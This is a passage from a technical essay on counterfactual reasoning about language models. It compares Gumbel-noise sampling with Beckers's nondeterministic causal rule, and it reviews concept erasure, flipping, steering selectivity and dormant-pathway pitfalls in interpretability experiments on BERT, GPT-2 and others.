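Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel mechanism with a model of human choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed value plus a random fluctuation, and the person picks the option with the highest total. They prove that if a sampler works this way, with more than two tokens and fluctuations drawn independently from one distribution, it matches the softmax probabilities only if the fluctuations are Gumbel noise. They say the assumption that a sampler works this way rests mainly on precedent, and a precedent from psychology is weak evidence about how a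 computer draws tokens.

Researchers have a better defence when they know the sampling code. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch's default categorical sampler implements the Gumbel mechanism. For text produced with that sampler, Gumbel noise describes how the program actually chose the tokens. If the researcher also saved the random state, rerunning the program from that state with the intervention applied gives the counterfactual without having to infer the noise.

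By the same reasoning, counterfactuals for text from another kind of sampler should use that sampler's own mechanism, even if it is unstable. Chatzi and colleagues tested inverse transform sampling, which lists the tokens in a fixed order and picks one using a single random number. Reusing the random numbers still produced text closer to the original than fresh draws, but not as close as with Gumbel noise. The distances that Ravfogel and colleagues report could therefore have been larger with another sampler, even for the same edits. If the sampler is unknown, as it may be with a commercial model, the counterfactual text depends on an assumption about the sampler that can't be confirmed from the text.

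### Comparing models with the same noise

Shared noise is also useful for comparing one model with another. Corvelo Benz and colleagues start with two models that are identical, though the evaluator doesn't know it. If each model uses its own random draws, they will answer some questions differently, and the evaluator may need many answers to be confident that they are equally accurate. If the evaluator couples the models, meaning that both use the same random draws, they give identical answers.

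Coupling doesn't change either model's expected score, so the expected difference is the same as with independent draws, but it can make the estimate of that difference more precise. Suppose "he" is the correct answer to a question, and two models give it with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. The expected difference in score is 0.3. With independent draws, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. With coupled draws, the difference is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The evaluator needs fewer than half as many samples for the same precision.

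Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Coupling reached the same error with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75% for more similar models and close to zero for very different ones.

Pairwise contests are another matter, because how often one model beats the other depends on how their answers pair up. In the example above, the weaker model wins 12% of contests with independent draws (0.4 × 0.3) and the stronger one wins 42% (0.7 × 0.6). With coupled draws, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 30%. The gap between them is 30 points in both cases, but with three or more models the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, in which three models produce the better answer with these probabilities:

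| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Second prompt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average win rate, independent draws | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| Average win rate, coupled draws | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

Model 3 comes first with independent draws and Model 1 with coupled ones.

A smaller effect of the same kind appeared in practice. GPT-4o judged answers to 500 user questions from six Llama models, including compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. The uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with its 8-bit version when the draws were independent, but came first alone when they were coupled.

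Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage under the usual method, which uses independent random draws, may come from chance. This is convincing for identical or nearly identical models, where independent draws produce wins that reflect no difference in quality. It is less clear that the coupled ranking is right in general. People who use two chatbots get independent answers, so win rates with independent draws correctly describe how often they would prefer each answer. Coupled win rates describe how the models compare when they share the same random draws.

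## The view that running the model again is enough

Beckers argues that a researcher can find out how a model would have answered a different prompt by giving it that prompt, even if the model picks its words at random. This is uncontroversial at temperature zero. Beckers extends it to higher temperatures by treating the model's token probabilities as basic, like the chance that a fair coin lands heads, instead of tracing each token to hidden noise. On this view, the researcher doesn't need to infer the noise, reuse it or know how the sampler works.

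### A causal model with chance left in it

In a structural causal model, the exogenous variables determine the values of all the other variables. Beckers's nondeterministic causal models drop this requirement. Each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values its causes might take, and nothing further determines which value it gets. In a language model's output, the causes of a token are all the tokens before it, including the prompt, and its distribution is the one the model computes from them.

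Beckers also needs a rule for what carries over from the actual case to the imagined one:

- If all of a variable's causes keep their actual values, the variable keeps its actual value.
- If any of its causes changes, the variable gets a fresh draw from its distribution given the new values.

Suppose X took the value x when its causes had the values c. After this observation, P(X = x | c) becomes 1, while P(X | c\*) is unchanged for every other combination of values c\*. The observation shows what c produced on this occasion, but Beckers holds that it shows nothing about what other values of the causes would have produced.

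Beckers (2024) introduced this approach in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* with the example of a patient who went untreated and did not recover. A structural causal model has to give her hidden characteristics that determine whether treatment would have cured her. Beckers's model treats both outcomes as possible. He allows that the world may be fundamentally deterministic, but denies that the factors behind an outcome always divide neatly into variables linked by stable equations.

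*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) also cites Gelman and Mikhaeil's example of someone who must play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber revolver, each holding one bullet. Suppose they spin the six-chamber gun and survive. Under Beckers's rule, they would have died with probability 1/7 using the other gun, because the first gun's spin gives no information about a spin of the second.

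The same paper proves that the rule gives the same answers as one particular structural causal model, at least for questions about a single change. In that model, each variable has a separate, independent hidden value for every combination its causes could take. For a language model, this means that every possible text has its own hidden value, which is the token that would come next. A run reveals these tokens only for the texts it passes through. A different prompt leads to other texts, whose next tokens are independent of the ones revealed. In the Gumbel model, by contrast, the noise belongs to a position in the text, so two different texts share the same noise at the same position.

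Beckers regards the unopened envelopes as a mathematical convenience with no counterpart in reality. Galhotra and Halpern proposed an equivalent theory in 2024, and Dawid, a longstanding critic of counterfactuals, had suggested the same independence assumption in 2000. All of them agree on what to do when a model includes every relevant cause and some chance remains, but this doesn't settle whether a language model's sampler is such a case.

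### The theorem on changed prompts

Beckers applies the rule to a model that received the prompt x and wrote the output y. For any different prompt x\*, he proves that

P(Y\* = y\* | X = x, Y = y, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*)

where the asterisks on X and Y mark the imagined case. The right-hand side is the model's ordinary output distribution for the new prompt. The original output y has dropped out, so it gives no information about the imagined one.

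The proof depends on every token of a reply having the whole prompt among its causes, so changing the prompt changes at least one cause of every token. The rule therefore draws each token afresh, and multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives the model's ordinary distribution. This holds even if the new reply starts with the same words as the old one, since the prompts before those words still differ. Beckers points out that the result doesn't carry over to systems in which each state depends only on the one before, such as the decision processes in Oberst and Sontag's medical example. In those systems, the imagined sequence can reach a state that actually occurred, and the rule then reproduces what actually followed.

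The proof does not account for one kind of prompt. Suppose a model answers a question about its favourite colour with "Blue, like the sea", and the new prompt is the same question followed by "Blue". Every token before the comma is the same as in the actual run, so the rule keeps "like the sea", whereas the theorem requires a new sample. This affects only prompts that add the model's own first words to the original prompt, but it shows that the theorem and the rule can give different results when a change comes partway through a text.

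For other changes of prompt, the probabilities are the same whether the question is associational, interventional or counterfactual. Beckers describes this as a collapse of Pearl's hierarchy, but stresses that the questions still differ in meaning, because what might have happened is not the same as what does happen, even if the probabilities are equal.

Anyone who can use a model can generate its counterfactual outputs this way, even if it is a commercial model with an unknown sampler. For multiple-choice or yes/no questions, repeated runs are enough to estimate the whole counterfactual distribution. For long texts, repeated runs provide only examples, because there are too many possible outputs to estimate the probability of each. Beckers suggests using the method to check models' explanations of themselves, by asking a model how it would have answered another prompt and comparing its prediction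 with its actual answers.

### Three readings of the sampler

Beckers's case rests on how we should interpret the step that picks a token. He distinguishes three readings.

On the literal reading, a language model is a program running on a deterministic machine. Its random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation that starts from a seed such as the time of day. Each token it generates is therefore a function of the preceding text and the generator's output, and Pearl's three-step calculation applies.

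On the ideal reading, the token is a truly random draw from the model's probabilities, and how a particular computer imitates randomness is irrelevant. Beckers prefers this reading, which is the one that leads to his theorem.

He places the Gumbel reading somewhere between them. Like the literal reading, it includes the sampling mechanism in the causal model. But it also lets a researcher replace one sampler with another and still call the result the same language model, which makes sense only if the sampler is a mere detail.

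Beckers argues against the literal reading with an example. Suppose a sampler uses the time of execution as its seed, and a user ran the prompt x on Tuesday. On the literal reading, the most likely output if the prompt had been x\* may be entirely different from the most likely output if the prompt had been x\* and the day had been Wednesday, though the day of the week has nothing to do with the prompt. Beckers concludes that literal counterfactuals are useful only for one exact implementation. He adds that the standard way to interpret programs that use chance is to treat their probabilities as basic and ignore how the computer samples from them.

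The example is less damaging than it seems, because a counterfactual about one run holds that run's circumstances fixed, including the fact that it took place on a Tuesday. Similarly, when I ask whether the aspirin stopped my headache, I am asking about that afternoon. If we average over many seeds, the literal reading gives the model's ordinary probabilities, so the seed matters only to someone asking about a single run. For someone asking how the model tends to respond, the ideal reading is the natural one.

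Beckers's own conditions raise a harder problem. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, he restricts his theory to causally complete models, in which the variables capture every relevant cause, and gives computer programs as a main example. But the pseudo-random number is also a cause of the token, and researchers can read and reuse it, as Chatzi and colleagues do by saving the generator's state. Beckers acknowledges that a deterministic process produces these numbers, and replies that people usually ignore such processes as implementation details. Ignoring them is a choice about what to count as the model, and it doesn't show that the token is chosen by irreducible chance.

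The paper does prove that some systems have no realistic deterministic description. Suppose a die determines an outcome, and a causal model records only whether the die showed a six. If it didn't, the outcome is still uncertain. A second variable recording which other number came up would remove the uncertainty, but it would have no meaningful value when the die showed a six, and Beckers requires every combination of values to be possible. This result doesn't apply to language models, because a program with a known random number generator does have a realistic deterministic description.

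The Gumbel reading also has more support than Beckers allows. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, it literally describes PyTorch's default sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues appeal to Thurstone's model to justify using Gumbel noise, although Beckers writes that the researchers who use it give no theoretical justification.

### What a bias towards the original text costs

Researchers ask what the output might have been with a different prompt. Beckers thinks that reusing Gumbel noise answers a narrower question, because it adds the condition that the output stays close to the original. He accepts that this is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer samples.

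The bias makes it harder to find counterfactual explanations like those of Wachter and colleagues, which need a small change in the input that leads to a very different output. Shared noise pulls the new output towards the old one, so a search can miss a small change that would often have led to a different answer.

Beckers gives an extreme example in which the model is equally likely to write any of 1,000 numbers in response to either of two prompts. If the model wrote 1 in response to the first prompt, counterfactual stability requires that it would certainly have written 1 in response to the second. Under his own rule, all 1,000 numbers would have been equally likely.

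His rule has the opposite drawback here. The prompt doesn't affect the probabilities, yet the rule implies that the other prompt would have led to a different number 999 times in 1,000. Someone using this rule to find explanations would have to subtract the variation that the original prompt produces by itself, or they would attribute chance differences to the change of prompt.

Beckers also objects that the Gumbel model adds assumptions beyond stability. He takes an example from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti in which changing the input alters the probabilities of three outcomes. Outcome 1 occurred before the change.

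| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Counterfactual, Gumbel model | Counterfactual, Beckers's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Outcome 1 has become impossible, so either 0 or 2 must replace it. Beckers's rule uses the new probabilities of 0 and 2 directly. The Gumbel model moves a further 0.05 of probability from outcome 0 to outcome 2, and Beckers says nothing we learn from the observation can account for this shift.

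The shift does have a source, which is visible once we calculate what the Gumbel model implies for the other possible observations. If outcome 0 had occurred, the model would have kept it with probability 0.87. If outcome 2 had occurred, it would never have changed to 0. The three cases together have to give outcome 0 its new probability, and they do:

0.3 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.40

The low 0.35 offsets the high 0.87. But Beckers is right that stability doesn't require these particular figures. A stable mechanism could instead keep outcome 0 with probability 0.80 and change outcome 1 to outcome 0 with probability 0.40, and the total would be the same.

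### Changes partway through a text

Beckers's theorem is about prompts. He leaves changes to the model's parameters, such as those Ravfogel and colleagues study, for future work. Applying his rule to steering or patching is therefore an extrapolation. It requires adding the activations or scores to the causal model as intermediate variables between the earlier tokens and the next one.

If steering is active from the first token of a reply, the rule gives every token a fresh draw, so running the steered model on the same prompt is enough. But suppose a reply is 20 tokens long, and we ask how it would have gone if steering had started at the eleventh. The first ten tokens have the same causes as before, so they stay, and the other ten get fresh draws from the steered model. Running the steered model from the prompt would wrongly redraw the first ten, so we instead give it the prompt and those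 ten tokens and let it continue.

An edit can also affect the scores for only one token, for example if the researcher changes the last layer's output at a single position, which later positions don't use. Suppose an edit to "The doctor said he was tired" lowers the probability of "he" from 0.7 to 0.4 in favour of "she". The rule redraws this word. With probability 0.4 it draws "he" again, so every later token has its original causes and the sentence stays the same. With probability 0.6 it draws "she", and every later token is redrawn too. If the researcher kept the original Gumbel noise instead, the sentence would stay the same with probability 4/7, and if the word changed to "she", the words after it would still use the original noise.

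In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple" and regenerate the rest. When they reuse the original noise, the model writes that purple is the colour of lavender. With fresh noise, it generates a reply thanking the user for asking and asking for their favourite. Under Beckers's rule, this reply is just as good an answer to what the model would have written as the one about lavender.

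Beckers's rule is therefore a poor way to look for the side effects of an edit. If steering lowers the probability of "he" from 0.7 to 0.699, the new word under the rule differs from the original about 42% of the time, almost entirely by chance. With no steering, it never differs. With shared Gumbel noise, the same edit changes the word 0.1% of the time. A researcher who adopts the rule would have to measure side effects by comparing the probabilities before and after the edit, because comparing individual texts would make almost any edit look disruptive.

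*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2023) develops a rival theory of causal models with chance, and a revised version of the paper criticises Beckers's rule. The criticism concerns the general theory, not its use for language models. Barbero imagines that the Swiss government tosses a coin to decide whether to declare war on Luxembourg, and the coin lands on peace. Under Beckers's rule, if the government had tossed the coin, it would have landed on peace, because it actually did. Anyone who based policy on such statements would conclude that tossing a coin is a safe way to decide. In Barbero's theory, the toss might have gone either way. Barbero credits Beckers with a possible reply, that counterfactuals are about past events, not future ones.

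Each of them is right about a different question. If a model refused a harmful request, we can reasonably say that in this run the same request would have led to the same refusal. But a developer needs repeated runs to learn whether the model will refuse the next user who sends it.

The two theories also differ on the doctor example. Both leave the words before the edit unchanged. But in Barbero's theory, an intervention lets everything downstream of it change, so even if "he" is drawn again, the doctor might have been late instead of tired. Beckers's rule keeps "was tired" in that case.

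### Building stability into the rule

Chatzi and colleagues show why counterfactual stability is appealing with the example of a model that wrote "A" when the probabilities of "A" and "B" were 0.6 and 0.4. An intervention changes them to 0.7 and 0.3. Under Beckers's unrestricted rule, the model would have written "B" with probability 0.3, even though the intervention made "B" less likely.

Beckers adds stability without assuming a sampling mechanism. A selection function lists the outcomes that may replace the observed one, and the rule rescales the new probabilities so that those of the listed outcomes add up to 1. For stability, the list contains the observed token and every token whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the observed token's. In the example, "B" isn't on the list, so "A" stays. Beckers also sketches a selection function for counterfactual explanations. It admits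 only outputs that differ enough from the original, relative to the change in the prompt, and that are at least as probable under the new prompt as the original was under the old one.

He doesn't test whether the restricted rule agrees with the model's own probabilities when we average over everything the model might have written. The numbers for "he" and "she" make this easy to check. If the model wrote "he", both words are on the list, because the probability of "she" doubled while that of "he" fell. The rule then gives "he" with probability 0.4 and "she" with 0.6. If the model wrote "she", only "she" is on the list, so it stays. Since the unsteered model writes "he" 70% of the time, the average probability of "he" is

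0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.28

But the steered model writes "he" 40% of the time. The same calculation for the other rules gives the right total:

| Rule | "he" if "he" was observed | "he" if "she" was observed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckers, unrestricted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Gumbel model | 4/7 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Beckers, restricted to stable outcomes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 |

The restricted rule counts some of the movement towards "she" twice, because it keeps every observed "she" and also changes observed "he" outputs to "she" at the steered model's full rate.

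The three-outcome example has the same problem. The restricted rule gives outcome 0 a probability of 0.4 when the observed outcome is 0 or 1, and a probability of 0 when it is 2, so the average is again 0.28 instead of 0.4. Beckers presents stability as a deliberate bias, so he could accept this mismatch as a result of asking only about outputs close to the original. But a researcher who used the restricted rule to estimate the effect of steering would conclude that steering raises the share of "she" from 30% to 72%, when the steered model writes "she" 60% of the time.

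## Whether flipping a concept changes only that concept

The debate over random draws assumes that the edit worked as intended. Suppose a researcher flips grammatical number from singular to plural in a model's activations, and the model then prefers "are" to "is". The forward pass is deterministic, so chance did not cause the change. The researcher may want to conclude that the model would have preferred "are" if it had represented the subject as plural. This conclusion holds only if the edit changed only grammatical number.

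### Erasing and flipping as geometry

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, (2, 3), and the first one holds grammatical number, with positive values for singular and negative values for plural. Erasing the concept sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives (0, 3). Flipping it reverses the sign, which gives (−2, 3). For an activation h and a concept direction w of length 1, the formulas are

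erased: h − (w·h)w

flipped: h − 2(w·h)w

where w·h is the activation's coordinate along w. Flipping moves the activation twice as far as erasure, in the same direction. Steering with a fixed vector differs from both because it moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started.

Erasure sends both (2, 3) and (−2, 3) to (0, 3), so the result doesn't show which one it came from. Flipping loses no information, because flipping twice restores the original.

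Flipping a concept also has a definite target, which erasing it lacks. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, illustrate this with the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which a model has to fill in the verb. Flipping the subject's number is meant to produce the activation the model would have had for "The boys with the keys". Erasing the number has no corresponding sentence, because English has no noun without a number. If singular sentences have first coordinates near 2 and plural ones near −2, no sentence has a first coordinate near 0, where erasing number would put it.

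Erasure makes more sense for concepts with a neutral value, such as sentiment. Flipping a concept by reversing the sign of its coordinate is right only if the two values lie at equal distances on either side of zero. If singular sentences had first coordinates near 5 and plural ones near 1, flipping a singular sentence would give about −5, far from the plural sentences.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

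Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure in *Amnesic Probing* to find out which properties of a word a model relies on. They studied BERT, a Google language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. If the model uses a property, removing it from the model's activations should make its predictions worse.

A property can occupy many directions, so they removed the directions in steps, using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until the classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

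Removing many directions may harm a model regardless of what those directions encode, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for BERT's final layer when the model could see the word it was predicting. The model's accuracy was about 94% before any edit.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
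|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Elazar and colleagues concluded that syntactic dependency, part of speech and named-entity type are important for predicting words, and that phrase boundaries aren't, at least at this point in the network.

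They repeated the experiment with the predicted word hidden, as in BERT's training. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while random removal lowered it only to about 55%. The drop was mostly in function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

The evidence is good for part of speech but poor for syntactic dependency. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowers accuracy to 12%. With the word hidden, the procedure's count of removed directions reached 820, more than the 768 available, so it had deleted everything. Erasure and random removal then both gave 4.7% accuracy.

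A further control tested whether erasure had removed only the intended property. The researchers gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output layer, expecting performance to recover if only the labels were missing. With the word hidden, accuracy after erasing coarse part of speech rose to 66%, well above the original 57%. The labels evidently gave BERT information about the hidden word that it had lacked before, so accuracy could recover even if erasure had also removed other information.

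These interventional results support a claim about the directions that INLP found. Elazar and colleagues caution that these directions only approximate the property, because the classifiers can use anything that correlates with the labels and the model may not represent the properties separately.

### Flipping relative clauses

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) extended INLP from erasing concepts to flipping them. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb belongs to the main clause, so it should be "is" to agree with "skater". A model that placed the verb inside the relative clause, "the officers love", might make it agree with "officers" and choose "are". If BERT uses the clause boundary as English grammar requires, changing its representation to place the verb inside the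 clause should cause more agreement errors.

Their method, AlterRep, takes the directions w that INLP found and splits the activation into its components along them and a remainder, h_N. With directions of length 1, their formulas amount to

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

where h⁻ encodes "outside the clause", h⁺ encodes "inside", and the sum runs over all the directions. With α = 1, the edit is a plain mirror image if the activation starts on the wrong side, and does nothing if it starts on the right side. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which stretches the activation as well. In the two-coordinate example, h⁻ is then (−8, 3) instead of (−2, 3), and h⁺ is (8, 3). They report similar trends with other values of α.

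The researchers learned eight directions for each of five types of relative clause, using 4,800 generated sentences of each type and control sentences without relative clauses. For example, they paired "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" with "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", where "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first. All the verbs were in the past tense, so the directions were unlikely to pick up the difference between singular and plural verb forms. They then edited the activation of the missing verb, one layer at a time, and measured the probability BERT gave to the wrong verb form as a share of its total probability for "is" and "are".

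Before the edit, this error probability was 8% in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. Moving the verb "inside" the clause raised the error probability by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase at layer 7 of 12. Moving the verb "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the error bars, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT originally preferred the wrong verb, moving the verb "outside" lowered the error probability by up to 16 points.

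The controls also matched the predictions from grammar. The edits made no significant difference when the two nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Edits along ten random sets of directions produced small changes that didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly. Only edits to the middle layers had the expected effects, even though probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer.

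Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that BERT uses clause boundaries in a way consistent with English grammar, and represents them partly in an abstract form shared by different types of clause. This is a claim about how the model generally behaves, so interventional evidence is appropriate. They call something "counterfactual" if it is altered in one respect and otherwise the same, and say that their method only approximates this.

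The experiment also gives a definite answer for each sentence, but this answer is about an activation with eight components changed. To go from "we reflected this vector" to "the model treated this verb as inside the clause, and everything else was the same", a researcher needs three things to be true:

- The directions carry that concept and no other.
- The new activation is one the network could reach on some input.
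- The output changes through the pathway the model normally uses.

### Directions that carry more than one concept

A direction can be perfect for reading a concept and still be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a model represents gender along a = (1, 0) and profession along b = (0.6, 0.8), which aren't at right angles. An activation with gender 2 and profession 3 is

2a + 3b = (3.8, 2.4)

A probe that reads gender without interference from profession must use a direction perpendicular to b, such as w = (0.8, −0.6). Flipping the activation along w gives (1.24, 4.32), which is −2a + 5.4b. Gender has gone from 2 to −2, as intended, but profession has also risen from 3 to 5.4. The probe reads gender correctly, but moving an activation along w changes both concepts.

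Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar gap between reading a concept and changing it in real models. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By correlational measures, most of the resulting features responded to only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over about ten features.

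The researchers next steered with the feature most correlated with each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. They defined a feature's selectivity as its effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others, ignoring signs. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, though spread over several other concepts. Some features did much better, with selectivity up to 1.29.

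When the researchers steered with two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the features' separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the features hardly interacted. Flips in the gender and profession example are also additive, because each moves the activation along a line by a fixed rule, but each flip changes both concepts. Two features that don't interact may therefore still each affect more than one concept.

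This experiment involved steering at five times a feature's maximum activation, which is much stronger than a plain flip, and its sentences came from an artificial grammar. Canby and colleagues tested AlterRep itself, along with several other methods, on BERT and natural sentences from Wikipedia. They changed the subject's number, which determines the verb, and checked what happened to the number of the noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "The boy with the keys". They trained separate "validation probes" for this and scored each edit on two measures:

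- Completeness is how closely the probe's reading of the target concept matches the intended value.
- Selectivity is how little the probe's reading of the other noun changes.

Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean. The table shows the best setting for each of four methods in BERT's final layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
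| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Canby and colleagues conclude that flipping a concept is far more reliable than erasing it, but the advantage comes entirely from completeness. The flipping method AlterRep was slightly worse than the erasure method INLP at leaving other concepts unchanged, although both used the same classifiers. AlterRep's selectivity score of 0.72 also measures the effect on only one other property.

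No method was reliable in every layer. Gradient-based flips, which adjust an activation until a probe's prediction changes, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

The low completeness of erasure may partly reflect the test. The validation probes were trained only on activations of real sentences, so nobody knows how they should respond to a noun with no number. Canby and colleagues think this is the likely reason erasure scores badly, since an erased activation, unlike a flipped one, has no natural counterpart.

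Their best setting for AlterRep complicates this explanation, because α was only 0.1. If α works there as it does in the 2021 formula, the flip turns (2, 3) into (−0.2, 3), which is much closer to the erased state, (0, 3), than to the mirror image, (−2, 3). The flip may therefore succeed because it crosses the classifiers' boundary, even if the result isn't close to the representations of plural sentences.

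### States that no sentence produces

Flipping a direction can create an activation that no input produces, even if the direction carries only one concept. Suppose singular sentences have activations near (2, 3) and their plural versions have activations near (−2, 1), because another feature happens to vary with grammatical number. Flipping the first coordinate of (2, 3) gives (−2, 3), which belongs to neither group. The later layers never had to process this combination in training, so their response to it may be weak evidence of how they process plurals.

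*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that various common interventions move activations away from the model's natural distribution. This can be harmless, for example if the activation moves only in directions that don't affect later layers. The paper calls the shift pernicious when it triggers behaviour that is normally dormant. It proposes penalising distance from natural activations when searching for a direction. This reduces both harmless and pernicious shifts, but the paper tests it only in a few simple settings.

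The size of an edit matters as well as its direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), lists large coefficients, incompatible combinations of features and simultaneous edits in several places as ways an edit can push activations outside their natural distribution. The relative-clause experiment uses a large coefficient in this sense, α = 4. The random-direction control might not reveal the problem, because it matches the number of directions but not how far the activation moves. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest comparing an edit with random changes of the same size, and using replacement values that occur naturally.

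Mueller and colleagues point out in their survey of causal mediators that zeroing a component, adding noise to it, and copying in its value from another input identify different kinds of components. Erasing a concept and flipping it could therefore lead to different conclusions about where a model uses the concept, even if both edits worked exactly as intended.

### Dormant pathways

An edit can produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens when a researcher patches a single direction. If act_A and act_B are the activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B along a direction v of length 1 gives

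patched act_B = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B) v

For the patch to change the output, v must differ between the prompts, and moving along v must be able to affect the output. But these two properties can come from unrelated directions. One, d, differs between A and B, but later layers ignore it. The other, m, could change the output but is dormant, which means that it has the same value on both prompts. If d and m are at right angles and each has length 1, we can combine them into

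v = (d + m) / √2

Let Δ be the difference between A and B along d. The patch then adds (Δ/2)(d + m) to the activation. This puts half of the difference along the ignored direction d into the dormant direction m, where it changes the output.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example of a model with three activation coordinates whose output is the sum of the second and third. On prompt A the activation is (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On prompt B it is (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output, the second is dormant, and the third is the real cause of the difference in output. Patching from A into B along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, as on prompt A.

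The patch looks like a success, although it left the third coordinate at 0. Patching the coordinates separately exposes the problem:

| What the researcher copies from A into B | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third coordinate | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

Direction v works only because it mixes the first two coordinates, neither of which has any effect when patched alone.

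The same direction would mislead someone using erasure or flipping. A probe along v distinguishes A from B perfectly. Erasing v from A's activation gives (1, −1, 1) and an output of 0, the same as B's, so the model appears to need v to produce A's output. Flipping along v gives (0, −2, 1) and an output of −1. Both changes in output come entirely from the second coordinate, which the model doesn't use on these prompts.

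Makelov and colleagues also found this in GPT-2 Small's name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in one layer's neurons that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They linked the effect to model editing, because patching one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes. An edit can therefore insert a false fact through a dormant pathway even in a layer that doesn't store the original fact, which could explain why such edits work in layers where researchers don't find the fact.

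They argue that such directions probably exist in most neuron layers between two communicating components, because these layers have many directions that nothing later reads. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. In the same task, they found a direction there that does encode name position, and checked its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They conclude that a successful patch also needs such evidence, but they don't reject subspace patching in general.

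### Can an edit pass these tests?

Recent work suggests that better erasure methods can pass some tests that earlier ones failed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, on three properties. With INLP, random projections did more damage than the targeted edit for two of the three properties, so the targeted edit provided no evidence that the model used those two. Random projections never did more damage than the targeted edit with mean projection or LEACE. For all three properties, models edited with the newer methods also recovered better than those edited with INLP when the researchers gave back the correct labels.

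This makes erasure more credible, but an edit can pass both controls and still work through a dormant pathway. Researchers have had more trouble determining how often this happens, partly because nobody knows which pathway a real model would normally use.

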